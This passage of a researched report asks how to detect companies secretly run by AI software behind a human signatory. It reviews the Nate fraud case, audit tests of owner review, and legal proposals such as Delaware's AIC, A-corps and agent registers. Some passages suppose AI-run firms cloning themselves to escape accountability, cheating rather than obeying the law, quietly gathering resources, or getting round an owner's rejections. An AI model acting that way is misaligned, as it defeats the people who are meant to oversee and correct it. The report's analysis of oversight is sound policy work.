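In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger with fraud for the opposite deception, allegedly passing off human work as software. Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand and that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025).

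The SEC's complaint (2025) describes how this allegedly fooled investors who looked into the company. One asked how often a human had to step in, and Saniger replied that automation succeeded at least 93% of the time. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. Prosecutors add that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate.

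The public learned about the workers from journalists. In June 2022, The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices, who said that workers in the Philippines entered the data for a significant portion of its transactions. Customers could have noticed one clue, since Nate sometimes placed their orders hours after they pressed the button. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

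No filing seems to have exposed Nate's human workers. The SEC's complaint relies on pitch decks, emails, meetings and an internal message that put the automation rate at "essentially zero", and it doesn't mention a revealing tax return or registry form. Nate was a private Delaware corporation, and the usual forms don't require such a company to report how much of its work is automated. Its bank presumably saw payments for the contractors, but many start-ups make similar payments for overseas call centres.

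The AI-directed retailer would probably be harder to expose than Nate. Hundreds of people did Nate's hidden work, whereas the retailer's signatory may be the only insider. Nate's orders were also suspiciously slow because people typed them in, but customers don't complain when an online shop is fast. Most importantly, Nate allegedly lied to investors, which gave the authorities a crime to investigate. The retailer has no investors and hasn't told anyone that a human chooses the pans it sells.

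Insider testimony also mattered in the case of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency start-up. In August 2026 a jury found that its founder, Japheth Dillman, had deceived investors by claiming that its automatic trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

### Evidence outside filings

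Several other kinds of evidence could separate the two retailers, but most of it stays inside the company until something goes wrong.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who can obtain it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | What the software proposed and what a person changed | The company, its auditor, and anyone with legal power to demand them | During an audit, lawsuit or investigation |
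| Approval times | Whether the person had time to read the proposal | The same people, and perhaps the supplier of the approval software | The same |
| Emails and chat messages | Whether the person asked questions or gave reasons | Opponents in a lawsuit, and agencies that can issue subpoenas | After a lawsuit or investigation begins |
| Whistleblowers | How the firm works in practice | Journalists, regulators and police | Whenever an insider decides to talk |
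| Interviews with the named officer | Whether the officer understands the firm's decisions | Banks, auditors, tax examiners and opposing lawyers | When one of them has a reason to ask |
| AI providers' monitoring | What instructions the software received, and how often they came from a person | The provider, and authorities with legal power to demand it | While the firm uses the service, and for as long as the provider keeps the data |

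Logs are most useful if they record what the owner read as well as what they approved. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which is about AI tools for finding a home, argues that the most reliable sign that users accept the AI's output without checking it is a high acceptance rate among those who seldom open the explanations. The equivalent at the retailer would be an owner who approves every contract and never opens one. Approval times are harder to interpret, since Yan's participants spent only about 8 seconds on each decision and still stopped most of the actions that went beyond the task.

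In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery. A customer suing over a pan handle that came off might ask for records of how the retailer chose the supplier. By then the logs of that decision may be gone, because a company generally has to preserve evidence only once it expects a lawsuit, unless another law requires it to keep the records. Many cases also settle before either side hands over many documents.

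Whistleblowers offer the best chance of learning about a firm early, as Nate's case suggests, but a firm without staff has few people who could become one. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It pays only for information about violations of securities law, so a signatory would receive nothing for reporting that software ran a lawful business.

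Opposing lawyers in a federal lawsuit can question an officer under oath for up to seven hours, far longer than a bank's phone call. This should expose a signatory who knows nothing about the business. It might not expose the chief executive of a machine organisation, who could study a good briefing from the software beforehand. Unexpected questions about particular decisions would be harder to prepare for than general questions about strategy.

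AI providers could have the earliest evidence, because they can see a model's instructions from the first day. A model that placed thousands of orders and rarely received a message from a person would stand out. But the owner might review the orders in a separate program that the provider can't see, and a provider can't monitor models that firms run on their own computers. Providers also look mainly for misuse. In June 2026, at Google's request, a judge barred an alleged phishing operation from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. A shop that sells real goods would give Google no similar reason to act.

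### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would have to check that a person reviews the firm's decisions and can change them. Old records can't reliably show this, because a good decision looks the same whether or not anyone reviewed it. A tester would have to change something and see how the person responds.

Nate went through an accidental test of this kind in October 2021, when a natural disaster in the Philippines left it with a backlog of purchases, according to the indictment as reported by PhilSTAR Life. An app that really ran on AI would have been much less likely to slow down. Removing a retailer's owner for a month might be similarly informative, but a well-supervised shop could also run smoothly for that long.

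A planned test would be better. An auditor who plants false invoices can find out whether a finance chief checks payments, and a tester could do something similar with business decisions:

1. The owner agrees to take part at some point in the next year, without knowing when.
2. The tester mixes plausible but bad proposals into the software's real ones, such as a price below cost or a supplier known for late deliveries.
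3. The tester records which proposals the owner rejects, and cancels any bad ones that the owner approves.
4. For some decisions, the owner makes a choice before seeing what the software recommends.
5. The tester checks that the software obeys each rejection and doesn't find another way to do the same thing.

With 40 bad proposals and 40 ordinary ones, the results might look like this.

| Person | Bad proposals rejected | Ordinary proposals rejected | Difference |
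|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising owner | 24 (60%) | 2 (5%) | 55 points |
| Signatory who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signatory who rejects a few at random | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but the people who approved each action in Yan's experiment would have scored about 54 points on the same measure. If a signatory rejected none of the 40 bad proposals, the tester could be 95% confident that the signatory catches fewer than about 7% of such mistakes. Unlike a count of past rejections, the test result doesn't depend on how often the software makes mistakes by itself.

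The fourth step allows a further check, using a measure from *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Among cases where a person's first choice differed from the AI's, it compares how often the person switched to the AI's choice when the AI was right and when it was wrong. An owner who exercises judgement should switch more often when the AI is right. An owner who always switches adds nothing to the decision, even if they spend hours on it.

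An owner who scored close to zero might be a careless supervisor rather than a deliberate front, but either way their review would have little effect on what the firm does. A high score could also mislead, because a second AI system might be finding the bad proposals for the owner. To check for this, the tester could ask the owner to explain a few rejections on the spot.

The main obstacle is that the tester would need the owner's consent and access to the firm's software. No American agency seems to have the power to demand either from a law-abiding private business.

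## Proposals to make companies declare that AI runs them

Legislators could make much of this detection unnecessary by requiring companies to say whether AI runs them. Recent proposals would do something like this through a new type of company, a register of AI agents or extra disclosure by listed companies. How much they would help depends on whether a firm that would rather not disclose would have to, who would check what it declared, and what penalty it would face for lying.

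### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's draft of 2 June 2026 would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial. A state committee would decide whom to admit and could exempt participants from particular rules.

The public filings of an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would reveal that software ran it. Its name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC". Its certificate of formation would have to name the owner, describe the company's purpose, and state that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business. An ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate doesn't have to include any of this.

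Before it deals with anyone, an AIC must also give its owner's contact details and registration number. It must state that the owner has limited liability and that the state doesn't endorse the test, and explain when the test will end and how to complain. The required disclosures don't include a plain statement that an AI agent runs the company, so a supplier who didn't know what "AIC" meant might not realize this.

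The AI-directed retailer would have to change its business to take part. The draft lets participants test their agents only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, the rule would let an AIC sell pans to a restaurant company but not to a household.

The draft's record-keeping rules would be more useful to an investigator than the label. The agent and the owner must each document every action they take in a signed record. Participants must keep their records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and the Secretary of State's office can audit them on request. If the agent had recorded 12,000 actions in a year and the owner had recorded three, an auditor would have good evidence of who ran the business. The operating agreement must also summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and the owner must amend it if a change to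 the agent makes the summary wrong.

The draft would reveal less about the humans behind an AIC. An AIC must have exactly one member, which can't be another AIC, and it dissolves if it has none. For AICs, this rules out Bayern's LLC with no members and LoPucki's pair of companies that own each other. The member can in principle be a human or a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or LLC. But only a Delaware entity can apply to the sandbox, and the applicant becomes the AIC's member. During the trial, the public certificate would therefore name another company as the owner, quite possibly an LLC whose owners appear in no public record.

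Each AIC would have a human representative, but that person's name and contact details would go to the registered agent, not on the certificate. Under the draft, a registered agent must already serve more than 50 entities that aren't AICs and keep a Delaware office open during business hours, with a human manager generally present. These requirements would presumably stop an AI-run firm from setting up its own agent. The agent must also follow any rules the Secretary of State makes about verifying its contacts' identities.

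The application form asks for a named contact and for the criminal and regulatory history of key staff. The public couldn't see the answers, because under the draft, Delaware's freedom-of-information law wouldn't cover records that regulators obtain from applicants and participants. Quinn says this exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. Regulators could share the records with other state agencies, federal agencies and some foreign regulators.

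That sharing might help with detection elsewhere. For example, the sandbox could supply a few of the confirmed AI-directed firms that the IRS would need to train a model. However, firms that volunteer for a supervised trial might behave differently from firms that want to avoid attention.

The penalties for a false filing are reasonably strong. The signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. Someone who loses money by relying on a false filing can sue the signer, the company or its owner if they knew it was false. The Secretary of State can also remove a participant from the sandbox and order its AIC to dissolve.

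None of this would apply to an ordinary LLC that let software make its decisions without disclosing it, because the draft doesn't require such a company to become an AIC. The draft does more to stop companies from operating as AICs without an AI agent, since a court can dissolve an AIC that has had none for 30 days.

The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, and Spotlight Delaware expects a legislator to introduce it in 2027. It needs a three-fifths majority in both chambers, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the two people who publicly argued for it have an interest in it. Patibanda-Sanchez would help to run the sandbox, and John Nay's company, Norm Ai, is helping to build it. Delaware would also collect fees from every AIC, a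 benefit that Patibanda-Sanchez mentioned at a public meeting in June.

### Argentina's bill and the argument with Harari

Argentina's government wants to allow companies with no shareholders, and in May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 general company law. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. Congress had not passed the bill by early July.

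The most autonomous version resembles a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), but it would still involve several people. A human legal representative would sign anything that needs a person's signature. A human promoter, roughly a founder, would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. A company subject to money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer.

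The bill would therefore give investigators a person to find. But The Next Web notes that the promoter's liability may not deter much once the company is making decisions that no person fully understands. The reported safeguards don't include a duty to disclose owners, and a company without shareholders might have no owner to disclose. The new category also seems optional, so an Argentine version of the AI-directed retailer could remain an ordinary company with a human signatory.

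President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. He argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

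Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026). He argues that a legal entity has its own assets, which people it harms can claim, and that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it is more important to know which assets those people can claim. He accepts that AI might look for loopholes but says that people do too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He adds that the Dutch company could abuse its power because the state had given it an army and territory to govern, whereas a court could dissolve an Argentine AI company or seize its assets.

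Milei also thinks Harari contradicts himself. Harari worries that AI will be reckless because it can't go to prison, but also that it will do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei concludes that an AI would have more to lose than a human executive and would probably obey the law.

Milei seems right about assets, because a customer with a burned hand is better off suing a company with money than a program with none. The argument about bankruptcy is weaker, because an AI might not care much about bankruptcy, and even one that badly wanted to avoid it might cheat rather than obey the law, depending partly on whether it expected to be caught. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could clone themselves to escape accountability.

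Milei has also argued that a defined legal category would make AI-run firms easier to regulate, because officials would know which companies to look at. This would be true of firms that chose the category. Neither he nor Harari seems to have discussed an AI that runs an ordinary company through a human signatory.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, a paper by the academics Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Registration would eventually be compulsory. The proposal is a response to the difficulty of tracing AI agents, which can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear within minutes. After an accident, a court may be unable to establish which agent caused it or whom the agent was working for.

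1. A human forms the A-corp, and a national registry records that person as its owner. A later change of owner takes effect only when the registry records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code for making digital signatures that others can check but not forge.
3. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One agent might be able to read the company's emails, and another to spend up to $100.
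4. When an agent places an order, the seller checks its signature and spending limit against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second. An order without a valid signature doesn't bind the A-corp.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signature back through the tokens to the A-corp and its human owner.

The article is slightly unclear about how public the owner's name would be. It proposes that A-corps disclose their owners when they form, but also says that an agent's credentials need not reveal the owner in ordinary dealings. It compares this to a card payment, where the shop checks that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

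Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would offer owners limited liability to encourage them to use A-corps, but they don't think this would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask for its credentials beforehand. Some agents would present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others wouldn't check because it takes time and money.

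Under the A-corp proposal, the law would eventually require an A-corp for any AI agent that takes economically significant actions, and would require businesses to check its credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

Having suppliers and banks ask AI agents for credentials is the best answer so far to the question of who would check, because they would all have a reason to. But a supplier has to know that it is dealing with an AI agent before it can ask. The rules would not apply to humans acting for themselves, and an email that software writes in the signatory's name looks like one from the signatory.

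The registry also wouldn't distinguish between the two kitchenware retailers. Both use software to order stock and pay suppliers, so both would need an A-corp. The entries would show that AI agents act for each firm, but not whether the owner reviews what they do. The agents' spending limits wouldn't reliably show this either. The supervising owner might let software spend up to $5,000 and review any larger payment before approving it, but the other signatory could set the same limit and approve every larger payment without review.

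Critics might worry that A-corps would help a dangerous AI gather resources quietly until it was strong enough to act against people. *How to Count AIs* replies that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would keep them where authorities could see and confiscate them. It adds that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would help stop a rogue one. The argument about visible assets is reasonable, but it helps only if the AI keeps all its wealth in an A-corp. The claim that other A-corps would help stop it is much more speculative.

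*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI-run corporation would already have an off-switch, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. Dissolving a company would end its power to trade and own things in its own name, but it wouldn't stop the software, and the government would first have to know which company to dissolve.

### The case against machine corporations

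Other writers think giving AI its own company would be a serious mistake. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any rights for AI, including "machine-only corporations", would lead step by step to people losing power. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, criticises Delaware's plan by name. Companies have gained many of the rights of people over several centuries, and an AI that ran one would in effect have those rights too, including the right to spend money to influence elections. Hoel also thinks an AI would win further rights more easily than a company does, because people readily see it as a person and it can argue its own case.

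The political risk would exist without the AIC, because the owner of an ordinary LLC can already let software decide how to spend the company's money. If Delaware dropped its draft, software could still influence elections through the AI-directed retailer, and the retailer would carry no label to warn the public.

Besides rejecting new legal forms, Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems. They also want AIs to be listed on a register and to make decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability. The AI-directed retailer would already comply with the rule on control if control meant the power to overrule the software. If it meant reviewing decisions, the retailer would be breaking the law, but an official would have to prove that nobody reviewed them.

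Readable decisions could make that easier to prove. But a court would see them only after someone sued, and an AI's written explanation doesn't always match what led to its decision.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that AI can take part in commerce without a new kind of legal person. Creating one might help developers avoid responsibility by letting them build autonomous systems and then disclaim control over them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but a car that owned nothing couldn't pay. California's AB 316 blocks part of this defence, and Delaware's draft tries to deal with the rest by requiring each AIC to hold a minimum amount of capital.

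Capital requirements may not work well for companies that cost almost nothing to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who argues that owners could split their business among many entities with little capital each. For example, a customer with a $600,000 claim could recover the full amount from a company with $1 million, but only $50,000 if the owner had divided the business among 20 companies with $50,000 each. Zucca adds that many of these entities would run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause harm across all of them at once.

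Delaware's sandbox would limit this kind of splitting, because the committee would have to approve a separate application for each use of an AI agent. A permanent law might not require separate approvals.

### Registers of AI agents

A government could register the software instead of the company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving individual running copies of AI systems an identifier, so that anyone dealing with a copy could look up information about it.

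Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme, in which a register would tie each AI system to at least one identified legal person. The register would also attach machine-readable legal limits, and software would check each of the agent's actions against them. They want organisations to admit only registered agents, and they describe withdrawing an agent's authority as a legal kill switch. One limitation they list is that some participants would be outside the framework.

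These schemes could make it much easier to find out whom an agent works for, but that may be only a company. If the kitchenware retailers registered their software, each entry would name an LLC, and an investigator would still need to find the human behind it. The entries would otherwise match, because both firms use the same software. An investigator could tell the firms apart only if the register also recorded who reviews the agent's decisions and how often, and somebody verified this.

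Rules that make chatbots identify themselves have a similar limit. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead customers about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Telling customers that they are chatting with software doesn't show them who sets the shop's prices, and both retailers would display the same notice.

### Disclosure by listed companies

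In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that listed companies explain what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and describe how their boards oversee its use, if they do. It also recommended that companies report how AI is changing their internal operations and what they offer to consumers, where the effects are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The committee advises the SEC on behalf of investors but can't make rules.

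Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was sceptical, arguing that existing rules already require companies to report the material effects of any new development and that the SEC shouldn't write detailed requirements for each one. Another objection is that investors will struggle to compare companies if each chooses its own definition of AI. A detailed account of how a company uses AI might also help its competitors, so lawyers would probably recommend vague language. The SEC doesn't seem to have acted on the recommendation, and its main proposals in 2026 would reduce what companies report.

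The section on board oversight could still distinguish the two retailers if both were listed. The supervised company could say that its chief executive reviews major purchases and that the board checks how often the executive overrules the software. If the AI-directed company said the same, it would be lying, and the SEC could charge it with fraud and its shareholders could sue. But it could truthfully say that its board receives a quarterly report on AI, and investors would learn very little from that.

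SEC staff have to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. They mostly read documents and ask questions, so they might not notice a false statement unless an insider complained. The recommendation also wouldn't affect private companies.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Would a firm that prefers silence have to declare? | Who would check? | What is the penalty for a false statement? |
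|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's draft | No | A state committee before admission, and the Secretary of State's office afterwards | Perjury charges, damages and removal from the sandbox |
| Argentina's bill | Apparently not | Unclear | The same sanctions as for other companies, according to Milei |
| A-corps, if compulsory | Yes, if AI agents act for it | The businesses it deals with | Civil and criminal penalties for false credentials |
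| Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations | Yes, if a law required registration | Courts, at least during lawsuits | It would depend on the law |
| Blycha and colleagues' register | Only if the law or its business partners insisted | Organisations that deal with the agent | Probably loss of the agent's authority |
| The SEC committee's recommendation | Yes, but only if it is listed | SEC staff and investors | Fraud charges and lawsuits |

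The compulsory schemes for private firms would mostly register the use of AI agents, and both retailers use them. Only Hoel and Aguirre's call for control by a natural person might distinguish the two retailers, if a law defined control as actual review.

### Whether limited liability would persuade firms to declare

Supporters of voluntary legal forms reply that companies would declare themselves because they would gain something by doing so. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter of Delaware's bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be the chance to test an autonomous company with a shield against liability. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) add in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that unless this kind of business has an accountable home in the United States, it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

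However, Zeberkiewicz himself compares the AIC to "any limited liability company", and the AI-directed retailer is already one. The retailer also does not need to move offshore to avoid questions about its software.

The AIC would add some protection. Courts occasionally hold an LLC's owner liable because the company was just the owner's instrument. The draft would rule this out for an AIC with enough capital, unless the owner had used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking or let it operate outside its stated purpose. If this protection would save the owner $200,000 and had a 1 in 200 chance of being needed each year, it would be worth about $1,000 a year, the same as the AIC's annual tax. The owner would also have to lock up capital, document every action and stop selling to households.

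Some firms might still join, such as an AI start-up that wants publicity or an exemption from a rule that blocks its business. These firms have little reason to hide, so their declarations would be useful for research but not for finding firms that want to stay unnoticed. Wyoming's DAO law also combines limited liability with a public label, and few companies have used it.

The threat of losing limited liability would be a stronger incentive to declare. A state could make owners personally liable for harm that an AI-directed company caused, unless the company had declared that AI ran it. An injured customer would then have a reason to find out whether the owner ever reviewed the software's decisions, and lawyers would do some of the checking that no agency does now. This might persuade many owners to declare, but it would put little pressure on those who didn't expect their company to harm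 anyone.

A cheaper option would be to add a question to a form that every business already files, such as the tax return. The question could be when the owner last changed or rejected a decision made by the company's software, and what the decision was. This would work better than asking whether AI runs the company, because honest owners would disagree about what that means. If 1% of the owners of America's 30 million businesses without staff wrongly answered "yes" to that question, there would be 300,000 mistaken declarations.

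The AI-directed retailer's signatory would have to answer "never" or lie under penalty of perjury. Some supervising owners with very good software might also answer "never", so the answer wouldn't prove that AI ran the firm. But the retailer currently operates lawfully, and a lie would give an investigator a crime to pursue. Congress would also have to decide whether the IRS could share the answers, since tax returns are confidential.
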